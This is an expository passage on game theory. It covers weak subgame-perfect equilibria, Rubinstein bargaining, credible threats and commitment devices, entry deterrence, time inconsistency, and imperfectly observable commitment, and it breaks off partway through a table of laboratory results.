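Computer scientists study many games whose payoffs are not continuous at infinity. In a game on a graph, players move a token from vertex to vertex forever, and the player who controls the current vertex chooses the next one. In a mean-payoff game, every player receives a reward after each move, and a player's payoff is the long-run average of their own rewards. Changing any finite number of rewards does not change this average. Strategies can therefore pass every one-shot check without being subgame perfect.

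For such games, theorists often use weaker equilibrium concepts, which Brice (2026) sets out in *The Weak Negotiation Function*. In a weak Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their strategy at only finitely many histories. In a very weak Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by a one-shot deviation. A weak subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a weak Nash equilibrium after every history.

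Requiring a very weak Nash equilibrium after every history would give the same concept, because every finite deviation has a last departure that can be undone. The two requirements differ if they are imposed only at the start of the game. For example, the plan to stop, and to choose L after continuing, is a very weak Nash equilibrium but not a weak one.

If payoffs in a game on a finite graph do not depend on how play began, the game always has a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium but may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. However, "always b" also counts as a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the player gets 0 from it and could get 1. The weak concept therefore makes sense only if players consider temporary departures from a plan and never abandon it for good.

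Brice's weak negotiation function determines which plays can result from a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. It works on a list of requirements, one number for each vertex, which is the lowest payoff that the player who controls the vertex will accept from there on. A play meets the requirements if, at each vertex it visits, the player in control gets at least that number. The function updates the number at each vertex v as follows:

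1. For each vertex w that the player at v can choose next, find the lowest payoff to that player among all plays from w that meet the current requirements.
2. Take the highest of these lowest payoffs as the new number at v.

This is the same calculation as β in Seven's procedure for finite games, but here there is no last move to start from, so the calculation starts with no requirements and raises the numbers step by step. Brice proves that, in a broad class of games that includes mean-payoff games, a play can result from a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it meets some list of requirements that the function leaves unchanged.

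A small graph with vertices A, B and C illustrates this. Player 1 controls A and can keep the token there or move it to B. Player 2 controls B and can keep the token there or move it to C, where it stays. Both players get 1 if the token reaches C and 0 otherwise. The first update gives 1 at C and 1 at B, because player 2 can move to C. It gives 0 at A, because player 2 might still stay at B forever. The second update covers only plays that give player 2 at least 1 from B. All of these reach C, so the number at A rises to 1, and further updates change nothing. Staying at A forever gives player 1 less than that, so it cannot result from a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. It can result from a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 plans to stay at B.

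Brice also uses the function to give a short proof that every mean-payoff game has a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice proves that deciding whether one exists with each player's payoff in a given range is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", but no known method quickly finds the answer in every case.

### Rubinstein's bargaining game

The principle is most useful in discounted games, where it holds in full. Its best-known application is to the model in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982), in which two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses it. If player 2 refuses, he proposes a division in the next period, and they alternate without limit until one accepts. A share x agreed after t refusals is worth δᵗx, and if they never agree, both get 0. After t refusals no payoff exceeds δᵗ,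 so the game is continuous at infinity.

We can guess an equilibrium in which every proposer keeps the same share x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one period later, which is worth δx now. The proposer has no reason to offer more than this, so 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The strategies are therefore:

- A proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) and offers the responder δ/(1 + δ).
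- A responder accepts δ/(1 + δ) or more and refuses anything less.

Yildiz (2012), in *Single deviation-principle*, checks the bargaining strategies one deviation at a time. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next period and gets 1/(1 + δ), which is worth δ/(1 + δ) now. It is therefore optimal to accept offers of at least δ/(1 + δ) and refuse lower ones. A proposer who offers exactly δ/(1 + δ) keeps 1/(1 + δ), and one who offers more keeps less. A proposer who offers less is refused and becomes the responder in the next period, which is worth only δ²/(1 + δ) now, so neither deviation benefits the proposer.

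With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the responder gets 0.474. A proposer who demands more gets 0.474 a period later, worth 0.426 now. The advantage of proposing first is about 0.053 and shrinks as the players become more patient. When δ is close to 1, they split the pie almost equally.

If the players differ in patience, Osborne and Rubinstein show that player 1 keeps a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two discount factors. For example, player 1 gets about 0.714 if δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, but only 0.357 if we exchange the two numbers, so player 2's greater patience can far outweigh player 1's advantage from moving first.

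### Many Nash equilibria but only one that is subgame perfect

Any division can result from a Nash equilibrium of this game, as Ray (2006) shows in *Binding Agreements I*. Suppose both players always propose 0.2 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, and each refuses anything less than his or her own share. Neither can get a better agreement by deviating, and delay only lowers their payoffs, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

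These strategies fail a one-shot deviation check at a history that is never reached when both players follow them. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and player 1 offers player 2 only 0.75. Player 2's strategy is to refuse and get 0.8 one period later. That is worth only 0.72 now, so player 2 would do better by accepting. The threat to refuse 0.75 is therefore not credible, like the incumbent's threat in the entry game.

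The one-shot check verifies a given equilibrium but does not show whether others exist. For that we need bounds on a proposer's payoff. Let M be the least upper bound and m the greatest lower bound of a proposer's payoffs across all subgame-perfect equilibria. With equal discount factors, M and m are the same for both players, since after each refusal the same game begins again with the roles exchanged.

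A responder who refuses can get at most M one period later, so the responder accepts any offer above δM. The proposer can therefore secure an amount arbitrarily close to 1 − δM, so m ≥ 1 − δM.

A responder who refuses also gets at least m one period later, and so rejects any offer below δm. A proposer who reaches agreement now therefore gets at most 1 − δm. If the proposer waits instead, the next proposer gets at least m, which leaves the current proposer at most 1 − m, worth δ(1 − m) now. This is less than 1 − δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm.

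Putting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − δm), and hence m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Putting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ). The responder can always get δ/(1 + δ) by refusing, and these two amounts add up to the whole pie. None of the pie can therefore be lost through delay, so the players agree in the first period. Rasmusen (2001) notes that this proof is easier than Rubinstein's and thinks it first appeared in a 1984 paper by Avner Shaked and John Sutton.

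Manea reaches the same result by narrowing the bounds on the proposer's share in rounds. With δ = 0.9, nobody can get more than 1, so a responder accepts anything above 0.9 and the proposer can secure about 0.1. The responder can also secure about 0.1 by refusing and proposing next, which is worth 0.09 now, so the responder refuses anything below 0.09 and the proposer gets at most 0.91. Repeating the two steps gives bounds of 0.181 and 0.837, and after 22 rounds the bounds are less than 0.01 apart.

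These bounds also solve the game with a deadline. If bargaining ends after one refusal, the proposer takes everything. Backward induction gives the first proposer a share of 0.1 with two possible proposals, 0.91 with three, 0.181 with four and 0.837 with five. Who proposes last matters a lot when the deadline is near, and the first proposer's share approaches 0.526 as the deadline moves further away.

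### What uniqueness depends on

Small changes to the rules can bring many equilibria back. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a version where player 1 makes all the proposals and neither player discounts the future. Every division can then be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 2 loses nothing by waiting, so refusing to take less than 0.8 passes the one-shot check it failed above. In another equilibrium the players never agree. Player 1 always demands everything, because player 2 would treat any other proposal as a sign of weakness and insist on the whole pie.

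If the players discount the future even slightly, player 1 gets everything. Let M now be the highest payoff player 2 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Refusing is worth at most δM to player 2, so player 1 never needs to offer more than that. Therefore M ≤ δM, which is possible only if M is 0.

Rubinstein also studies players who pay a fixed cost for each period of delay. If player 1's cost c₁ is lower than player 2's cost c₂, player 1 takes the whole pie, however small the difference. If player 2 refused and proposed next, player 2 would have to offer player 1 at least 1 − c₁, and would be left with at most c₁ − c₂ after the cost of delay, which is negative. If both costs equal c, any division that gives player 1 at least c can result, and if c is at most 1/3, some equilibria involve delay. Because the result is so extreme when costs differ, this version is a poor guide to real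 bargaining, where nobody knows the costs so exactly.

Delay can also occur with ordinary discounting if the pie can be divided only into large pieces. Osborne and Rubinstein state that with two indivisible units and a discount factor between 1/2 and 1, the players may reach agreement in any period. In Busch and Wen (1995), *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players also play a simultaneous-move game in each period without agreement, and its outcome determines their payoffs for that period. This model can also have several subgame-perfect equilibria.

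### A checking routine

For any proposed equilibrium, the check goes as follows:

1. Make sure the principle applies. It does if the game is finite, or if players discount the future and the payoffs in each period have fixed limits.
2. Sort all histories into classes, so that within each class the strategies lead to the same play from then on. In a repeated game, for example, one class might contain all histories after which the players are punishing someone. Include histories that only deviations can produce.
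3. For each class and each player who moves there, write down an inequality. On one side is the payoff from following the strategy. On the other is the best payoff from a different action now, followed by a return to the strategy.
4. Find the discount factors for which all the inequalities hold. If one of them fails, the strategies are not subgame perfect.

Bargaining among three players shows why the unreached histories matter. One player proposes a division and the other two respond in turn. Whoever refuses first makes the next proposal. Ray describes punishments, which he credits to Herrero and Shaked, that can support any division as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At the start the players expect a particular division, such as a third for each. The strategies are:

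- The proposer proposes the expected division and the others accept it.
- If the proposer proposes something else, the first responder whose offer is 1/2 or less refuses. Everyone then expects this responder to propose taking the whole pie. Responders with offers above 1/2 accept.
- If a responder refuses when the strategies require acceptance, the others treat whatever this player proposes next as a deviation.

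A responder refuses every proposer who deviates, because the proposer must offer at least one of the two responders 1/2 or less. In the table, s is a player's share in the expected division and y is an offer in some other division.

| History | Following the strategy gives | Deviating once gives | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer, when the players expect a particular division | s | 0 | s ≥ 0 |
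| Responder to the expected division | s | 0 | s ≥ 0 |
| Responder to another division, with y at most 1/2 | δ | at most y | δ ≥ y |
| Responder to another division, with y above 1/2 | at least 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| Proposer after a wrongful refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |

The only inequality that restricts δ is δ ≥ y for every y up to 1/2, so these strategies are subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2. This inequality applies only after a proposer has deviated, so an analyst who checked only the equilibrium path would miss it and conclude that the strategies work for every discount factor.

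The same strategies fail with two players, because the only responder would have to refuse every unexpected offer y, even one close to 1, to get the whole pie a period later. That would require δ ≥ y for every y up to 1, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies.

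## Telling credible threats from empty ones, and making a threat credible

In the three-player game, a responder refuses a proposer who deviates because refusing then gives the responder a higher payoff than accepting. We can test any threat by making the same comparison at the history where the player would have to carry it out. The threat is credible if, given everyone's later plans, carrying it out gives the player at least as high a payoff as any other action. The incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game is not credible, because after entry the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 2 from accommodating.

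These are continuation payoffs, so they include everything that follows from the response. A threatened price war that costs a firm 1 this year is credible if it brings later gains worth more than 1 now.

Announcing a threat does not make it credible. Rasmusen notes that if the incumbent could first tell the entrant it would fight, the entrant would ignore the message, because the payoffs after entry would be the same. The harm a threat would do to the other side does not make it credible either. In Rasmusen's lawsuit example, a plaintiff who has not prepaid the lawyer drops the case even if a trial would cost the defendant a great deal.

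### Schelling on binding oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out how people make such threats believable. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw people use the idea all the time.

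*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) separates threats from warnings. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a response that its maker would rather not carry out when the time comes. It is not credible unless the maker first does something that makes carrying it out the better choice, which usually means giving up some freedom.

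Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer's claim that he will not go above $16,000 is empty, because he would still gain $1,000 by buying at $19,000. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, so he would refuse it. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have the same effect.

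The incumbent in the entry game could use the same device. If it must forfeit an amount f when it accommodates, then after entry it gets 2 − f by accommodating and 1 by fighting, so any f above 1 makes the threat to fight credible. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent keeps its full payoff of 4 because it never pays the forfeit.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had suggested in 1957 that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the other player more than the one who makes it. Schelling disagreed, since what counts is whether the threatener has arranged to have no better choice. He also pointed out several ways in which such an arrangement can go wrong:

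- The third person may release the threatener. After entry, the incumbent gains 1 if it can accommodate without the forfeit, and the third person gets nothing if the incumbent fights. Both gain if the incumbent buys its release for 0.5, and an entrant who foresees this will enter. Schelling suggests betting with many people, who would be costly to bring together.
- The other side may not heed the threat. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability q, the incumbent expects 4(1 − q) + q from binding itself and 2 from not doing so. Binding itself is worthwhile only if q is below 2/3.
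- The other side may already have bound itself. If the entrant has signed contracts that it cannot escape, the forfeit only ensures a price war.

A promise needs the same kind of binding if its maker would later gain by breaking it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but he has no way to do so. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued because it lets them make promises that lenders and customers can rely on.

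A threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the threatener too much, but dividing the punishment into smaller steps can make it more credible. For example, a country that threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses any of it would harm its own interests by following through. A threat to withdraw a little aid after each misuse is more credible, and making the first small cuts makes the later ones easier to believe.

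The power to bind oneself can also be a weakness. A voter who could prove how he voted could sell his vote, but others could also force him to vote as they wished. The secret ballot protects him because he cannot show that he has complied.

### Paying for a price war in advance

An incumbent without a reliable third person can spend money instead. Suppose that fighting requires extra capacity at a cost of c, and that the payoff of 1 from fighting already includes this cost. If the incumbent buys the capacity before the entrant decides, fighting still gives 1, but the incumbent now bears the cost even if it never fights. Its payoffs are:

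| | Without early investment | With early investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Entrant stays out** | 4 | 4 − c |
| **Entry, then accommodation** | 2 | 2 − c |
| **Entry, then a price war** | 1 | 1 |

We solve this game backward from the last move. After investment and entry, the incumbent gets 1 by fighting and 2 − c by not fighting, so it fights if c exceeds 1. The entrant would then get −1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 4 − c. Without the investment, the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 2. The incumbent therefore does better by investing if c is between 1 and 2.

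With c = 1.5, the incumbent invests, gets 2.5 and never uses the capacity. With c = 0.8, investing would be useless, because after entry the incumbent would still get more from accommodating (1.2) than from fighting (1). With c = 2.5, investing would deter the entrant but leave the incumbent only 1.5. An incumbent facing a cost of 0.8 would be better off if the capacity cost 1.2 and fighting still gave 1, since it would end with 2.8 instead of 2.

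The spending also has to be irreversible. If the incumbent could resell for 1 the capacity it bought for 1.5, accommodating after entry would leave it with 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. That is more than it would get by fighting, so the entrant would come in.

The prepaid lawyer in Rasmusen's lawsuit works in the same way. A plaintiff who has spent 5 on filing and 20 on the lawyer will go to trial. If the defendant expects to lose 10 in damages and 40 in legal fees, it will pay up to 50 to settle. A plaintiff who can make a single final offer asks for 50 and ends up with 25. But the defendant can also pay its lawyers in advance, for instance by keeping them on salary. It would then pay at most 10 to settle, so the plaintiff would not sue, and the defendant would have spent 40 to avoid paying 50. If the two sides would otherwise have split the difference and settled for 30, though, settling would have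 been cheaper.

### Leading in a quantity duopoly

A firm can also gain by committing to an action rather than a response. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm produces q, the other's best output is (12 − q)/2. If they choose simultaneously, the only outputs that are best responses to each other are 4 units each, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

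In the Stackelberg version, firm 1 chooses its output first and firm 2 sees it before choosing its own. If firm 1 produces q₁, firm 2 produces (12 − q₁)/2, and the price is also (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 therefore earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, the price is 3, and firm 1 earns 18 while firm 2 earns 9.

The sequential game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both firms produce 4. Firm 2 plans to produce 4 whatever firm 1 does, and firm 1's best response to this plan is 4. But if firm 1 produced 6, firm 2 would earn 8 by producing 4 and 9 by producing 3, so its plan is an empty threat. A more extreme threat would give firm 2 the monopoly profit of 36. Firm 2 plans to produce 6 if firm 1 produces nothing, and otherwise to produce 12, which drives the price to zero. Firm 1 can't earn anything against this plan, so it may as well produce nothing.

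Firm 1's lead depends on its being unable to change its output later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5 units, compared with 18 if it stayed at 6. If firm 1 were free to make that cut, firm 2 would not believe that it would produce 6 units, and both firms would return to producing 4 each.

### Capacity as a commitment

Dixit (1979) pointed out in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* that an incumbent will try to use its decisions before entry to influence what a prospective entrant expects to happen afterwards. In the 1980 version of the paper, the incumbent does so by installing capacity. After entry, the two firms choose their outputs simultaneously. The incumbent treats the cost of its installed capacity as already spent, so it is willing to produce more than if it still had to pay for it, while the entrant has to count the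 cost of capacity for every unit.

We can illustrate this by adding a capacity cost of 3 per unit of output to the duopoly. If the incumbent has built no capacity in advance, each firm produces 3 units and the entrant earns 9, before paying any fixed cost of entry. If the incumbent has plenty of capacity, it produces 5 units, the entrant produces 2, and the entrant earns 4. The incumbent can therefore make any output from 3 to 5 credible, but none above 5. If it built 6 units of capacity, the entrant would know that one would stand idle after entry.

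A monopolist with these costs would build 4.5 units, which would leave an entrant 5.06. What happens depends on the fixed cost of entry:

| Fixed cost of entry | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Above 9 | Entry would not pay even if the incumbent had built nothing in advance. |
| From 5.06 to 9 | The monopolist's usual 4.5 units are enough to keep the entrant out. |
| From 4 to 5.06 | The incumbent has to build between 4.5 and 5 units, and it does so because this earns at least 20, while allowing entry earns about 10. |
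| Below 4 | No credible output keeps the entrant out, so the incumbent builds 4.5 units and shares the market. |

With other numbers, the capacity needed can cost so much that the incumbent prefers to let the entrant in.

The incumbent uses all its capacity in all these cases. In Michael Spence's 1977 model, by contrast, firms hold idle capacity to deter entrants. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced this result to an equilibrium that was not subgame perfect. However, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that an incumbent may hold idle capacity and deter entry if firms compete on price afterwards, so idle capacity is not always a sign of an empty threat.

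More investment does not always deter entry. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) distinguish investments that make an incumbent "tough", which reduce the entrant's profit, from those that make it "soft", which raise that profit. To deter entry, an incumbent will spend more than usual on cutting its own costs but less than usual on advertising that enlarges the whole market.

*Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) shows that uncertainty weakens the commitment. In its example, the price is 3 − Q, and each unit costs 1 in capacity and 1 in production. If an entrant has to install at least 0.2 units, the incumbent can deter it with 0.8 units, because the price after entry would be 2, just enough to cover the entrant's costs. The incumbent earns 0.16 by deterring the entrant and 0.125 by letting it in.

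Now suppose the 3 in the price formula is equally likely to turn out to be 11/3 or 7/3, and the firms learn which only after building. If demand is low, the incumbent will leave part of its 0.8 units idle, which keeps the price high enough for the entrant to make a profit on average. The incumbent would need about 1.03 units to keep the entrant out, which would cut the profit from deterrence to about 0.03. Sharing the market still earns 0.125, so the incumbent lets the entrant in.

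### When moving first hurts

A leader in the duopoly can always choose 4 units, and the follower will respond with 4, so the leader can earn at least the Cournot profit of 16. The same argument works in any game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium when the players move simultaneously, provided the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions.

Committing to a particular move fails if a player needs to stay unpredictable, as in matching pennies, where the first mover always loses. A leader can avoid this by committing to probabilities and keeping the drawn move hidden. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) studies this kind of commitment. In matching pennies, committing to even odds brings the leader's average payoff back to 0.

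Moving first can also help a player less than it helps the opponent. Suppose two firms with no costs set prices for similar products, and each sells 12 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one chooses first, it charges about 4.29, knowing that its rival will also charge more. The rival charges about 4.07 and wins some of the leader's customers. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2, so each firm would rather go second.

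### Time inconsistency

A player who cannot commit may lose even if nobody else has made a threat. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this can happen to a government that wants only what is best for its citizens. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the outset but its maker would later want to abandon it. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood protection there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best policy, and people build because they foresee this.

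Their best-known example concerns inflation. In a simple version, inflation of π percent causes society a loss of π²/2, but each percentage point above what people expected brings a gain of 4, because it temporarily raises employment. People form their expectations when they agree on wages, and the government chooses inflation afterwards. Another percentage point then adds 4 to the gain and π to the loss, so the government raises inflation to 4 percent whatever people expected. People know this and expect 4 percent, so employment does not rise and society is left with a loss of 8.

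If the government could commit to zero inflation, society would lose nothing. An announcement of zero inflation is not credible on its own, because if people believed it, the government could gain 16 − 8 = 8 by inflating anyway. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended policy rules that a government cannot change quickly.

Conitzer uses a small game to measure the value of commitment. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

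| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 chooses L and both get 1. If player 1 can commit to D, player 2 chooses R and player 1 gets 2. Announcing D is not enough, since player 1 would gain 1 by switching back to U. Committing to play D with a probability just above one half still makes player 2 choose R, and gives player 1 almost 2.5.

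A person can have the same problem with himself. Schelling takes from Luce and Raiffa the example of a dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet because he does not trust himself to still want to later.

### Partial commitment

Many real commitments narrow a player's later choices without fixing a single action. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) model a leader who publicly picks a set of actions from a given list. The leader and follower then move simultaneously, and the leader must choose from that set. If every set on the list contains a single action, this is the Stackelberg game. If the list has just one set, which contains every action, it is the Cournot game.

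In the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q, suppose firm 1 can commit only to producing less than 7 units or to producing at least 7. If it picks the lower range, both firms produce 4 and it earns the Cournot profit of 16. If it picks the upper range, it would like to produce less than 7 but cannot, so it produces exactly 7. Firm 2 then produces 2.5, and firm 1 earns 17.5. If the dividing line were 6, firm 1 would earn the full Stackelberg profit of 18 by committing to the upper range. This commitment earns more than the Cournot profit for any dividing line between 4 and 8.

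Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the leader never gets less than its lowest Cournot payoff if the sets it can commit to divide all its actions into separate intervals. It can get less if the sets are more complicated. In their example, the price is 4 − Q, where Q is total output, and producing q units costs 3q − 0.4q². In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. The leader can commit either to a middle range of outputs, above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or to an outer set of all other outputs.

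If the leader picks the outer set, the follower may expect an output of only 1/8 and produce a lot. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but this lies in the middle range that it has given up. The best output left is 1/8, so the follower's expectation is correct, and the leader earns only about 0.024. The leader therefore prefers the middle range, where it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081, which is less than it would get if it could not commit at all. In another equilibrium, the leader picks the outer set and gets its Cournot payoff, so the loss depends on what the follower expects.

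### Audience costs and sunk-cost signals

In a military crisis, a challenger often cannot apply the credibility test, because only the defender knows how much it values the disputed territory. In 1997, James Fearon compared two ways for a defender to convince the challenger that it would fight. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, and bear those costs whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by publicly staking its reputation on a threat. Political scientists call the loss it would suffer by backing down an audience cost. Like the incumbent's forfeit, the defender incurs this loss only if it does not carry out the threat. Unlike Dixit's capacity, sunk costs in this setting do not change the defender's later choice and help only by revealing what that choice would be.

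*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a third method. The defender commits to a rule for sending costly signals before it learns how much it will value the territory, but stays free to fight or concede.

In one of their numerical examples, the territory is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. War reduces the defender's payoff by 1.5, and the defender wins with probability 0.6. Fighting therefore gives 0.3 to a resolved defender and −1.02 to an unresolved one, while conceding gives 0. Sixty percent of challengers want the territory enough to attack even if they are sure the defender will fight. The others attack a defender who is certain to concede but not one who is certain to fight.

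An unresolved defender who passes for a resolved one has a 40 percent chance of keeping territory worth 0.8, an expected gain of 0.32. With ordinary sunk costs, a resolved defender therefore has to spend 0.32 to distinguish itself. With audience costs, an unresolved defender who bluffs is attacked with probability 0.6 and then has to back down. An audience cost of about 0.53 is enough to deter the bluff, since 0.6 × 0.53 is about 0.32. No defender ever incurs this cost, so audience costs of this size are better for the defender than either kind of spending.

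When a rule fixed in advance dictates what each kind of defender does, neither can imitate the other, so the rule only needs to make them act differently. The smallest visible expense is enough, and the rule should assign it to the less likely kind. Suppose that expense is 0.1 and the defender is 80 percent likely to be resolved. A resolved defender then does nothing and an unresolved one spends 0.1, for an expected cost of 0.02, compared with 0.256 for ordinary sunk costs. Spending now reveals weakness instead of resolve, which Sawada and colleagues call a reversal of meaning.

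They prove that such a rule is better for the defender than audience costs whenever the available audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing. The rule also makes war less likely, because war then occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger who would attack anyway. With small audience costs, some challengers attack because they suspect a bluff and then find that the defender is resolved. Very large audience costs can also lead to more wars, by forcing unresolved defenders to fight. Researchers have found considerable evidence that audience costs exist, but much less that they are usually large enough to bind a government, so the case for the rule may apply widely.

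The rule must also be credible. An unresolved defender who follows it loses 0.1 and then concedes, for a payoff of −0.1. If it did nothing instead, it would be taken for resolved and could expect 0.32, so something has to stop it from breaking the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated systems, and they cite the US DEFCON scale of military readiness as an existing system that ties visible and costly steps to set conditions. But a threat level is easier to write into a law than a government's own resolve. If only the government knows how resolved it is, a challenger can't tell whether it has followed the rule. And if the government can sometimes override the rule, doing nothing is weaker evidence that it would fight. Sawada and colleagues leave such imperfect commitment to future research.

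## What changes when earlier moves are seen imperfectly

A firm that builds capacity in secret moves first but cannot influence anyone by doing so. In the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q, a follower who cannot see the leader's output has to guess it, so both firms produce 4 units, as if they had chosen simultaneously. The leader earns its extra profit only if it moves first and the follower sees what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves and found that even a little noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage.

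### Bagwell's example

The leader and the follower each choose S (for Stackelberg) or C (for Cournot). The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always gains 1 by matching the leader's action. The leader gets 1 more from playing C than S, whatever the follower does, and 2 more when the follower plays S rather than C. If they choose simultaneously, the leader therefore plays C, the follower matches it, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader plays S because it yields 5, while C yields 4.

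Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which matches the leader's action 99 percent of the time. We can check both pure strategies of the leader:

- If the leader is certain to play S, the follower knows this in equilibrium and concludes that any signal c is an error. The follower therefore plays S after either signal. But then the leader would get 6 by switching to C, so this is not an equilibrium.
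- If the leader is certain to play C, the follower concludes that any signal s is an error and plays C after either signal. The leader gets 4 and would get 3 from S, so this is an equilibrium.

The only pure equilibrium therefore gives the leader 4, as in the simultaneous game. The same argument works if the signal is right 99.9999 percent of the time, because it requires only that errors be possible. Bagwell proved that the pure equilibria of the noisy game and the simultaneous game coincide whenever the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions.

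This result depends on the follower's very small incentive to ignore the signal. If the leader always plays S, a follower who trusts the signal wrongly plays C one time in a hundred and loses 1 each time, an average loss of 0.01. The leader has much more at stake. If the follower trusts the signal, the leader expects 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C.

### The reply from mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion holds only for pure strategies. If the players may randomize, the noisy game also has an equilibrium close to the one under perfect observation.

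Suppose the follower expects S with probability q before seeing the signal. After signal c, the leader is more likely to have played C if 0.99(1 − q) exceeds 0.01q, which means q is below 0.99. After signal s, the leader is more likely to have played S if q is above 0.01. The follower therefore does best to trust the signal when q is between 0.01 and 0.99, and ignores it only when already more than 99% sure of the leader's action.

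Suppose the leader plays S with probability exactly 0.99. After signal s, the follower plays S. After signal c, the two actions are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent and may play S with some probability x. For the leader to be willing to randomize, S and C must give the same expected payoff:

3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01x) = 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99x)

The solution is x = 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49, which gives the leader about 4.99, almost as much as under perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens call this the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 percent of the time and earns about 4.01.

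Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed these three equilibria with game-solving software and found that the one with high commitment exists as long as the signal is at least 75 percent accurate. In that equilibrium, the leader earns 4.875 when the signal is 90 percent accurate and 4.5 when it is 75 percent accurate, so the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the noise grows.

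Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to cover games with several leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs take special values, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

It is less clear why players would end up in this equilibrium rather than the pure one. The leader is indifferent between S and C, so has no particular reason to play S exactly 99 percent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory for choosing among equilibria, based on work by John Harsanyi and Selten, and it selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Schlag and Oechsler (1997), in *Loss of Commitment*, found less support for that equilibrium when they studied populations of players who learn or imitate over time. Only one of the adjustment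 processes they examined always led to the Stackelberg outcome. The others could all end at Cournot, and in typical cases Cournot was the only long-run result, even as the noise approached zero.

### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, who never met the same opponent twice. In their game, which was much like Bagwell's, the leader would earn 4.80 German marks at the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 at the Cournot outcome. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew one of a hundred numbered chips to determine whether the signal would be correct. The experimenters wrote the signal on the sealed envelope, and the follower wrote a response next to it.

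Three groups of 40 students played five rounds, with a different signal accuracy for each group. Because play with the 90 percent signal was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller had another 22 students play that version for ten rounds. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S.

| Signal accuracy | Leaders | S in the first round | S in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
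| 100 percent | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 99 percent | 20 | 13 | 19 |
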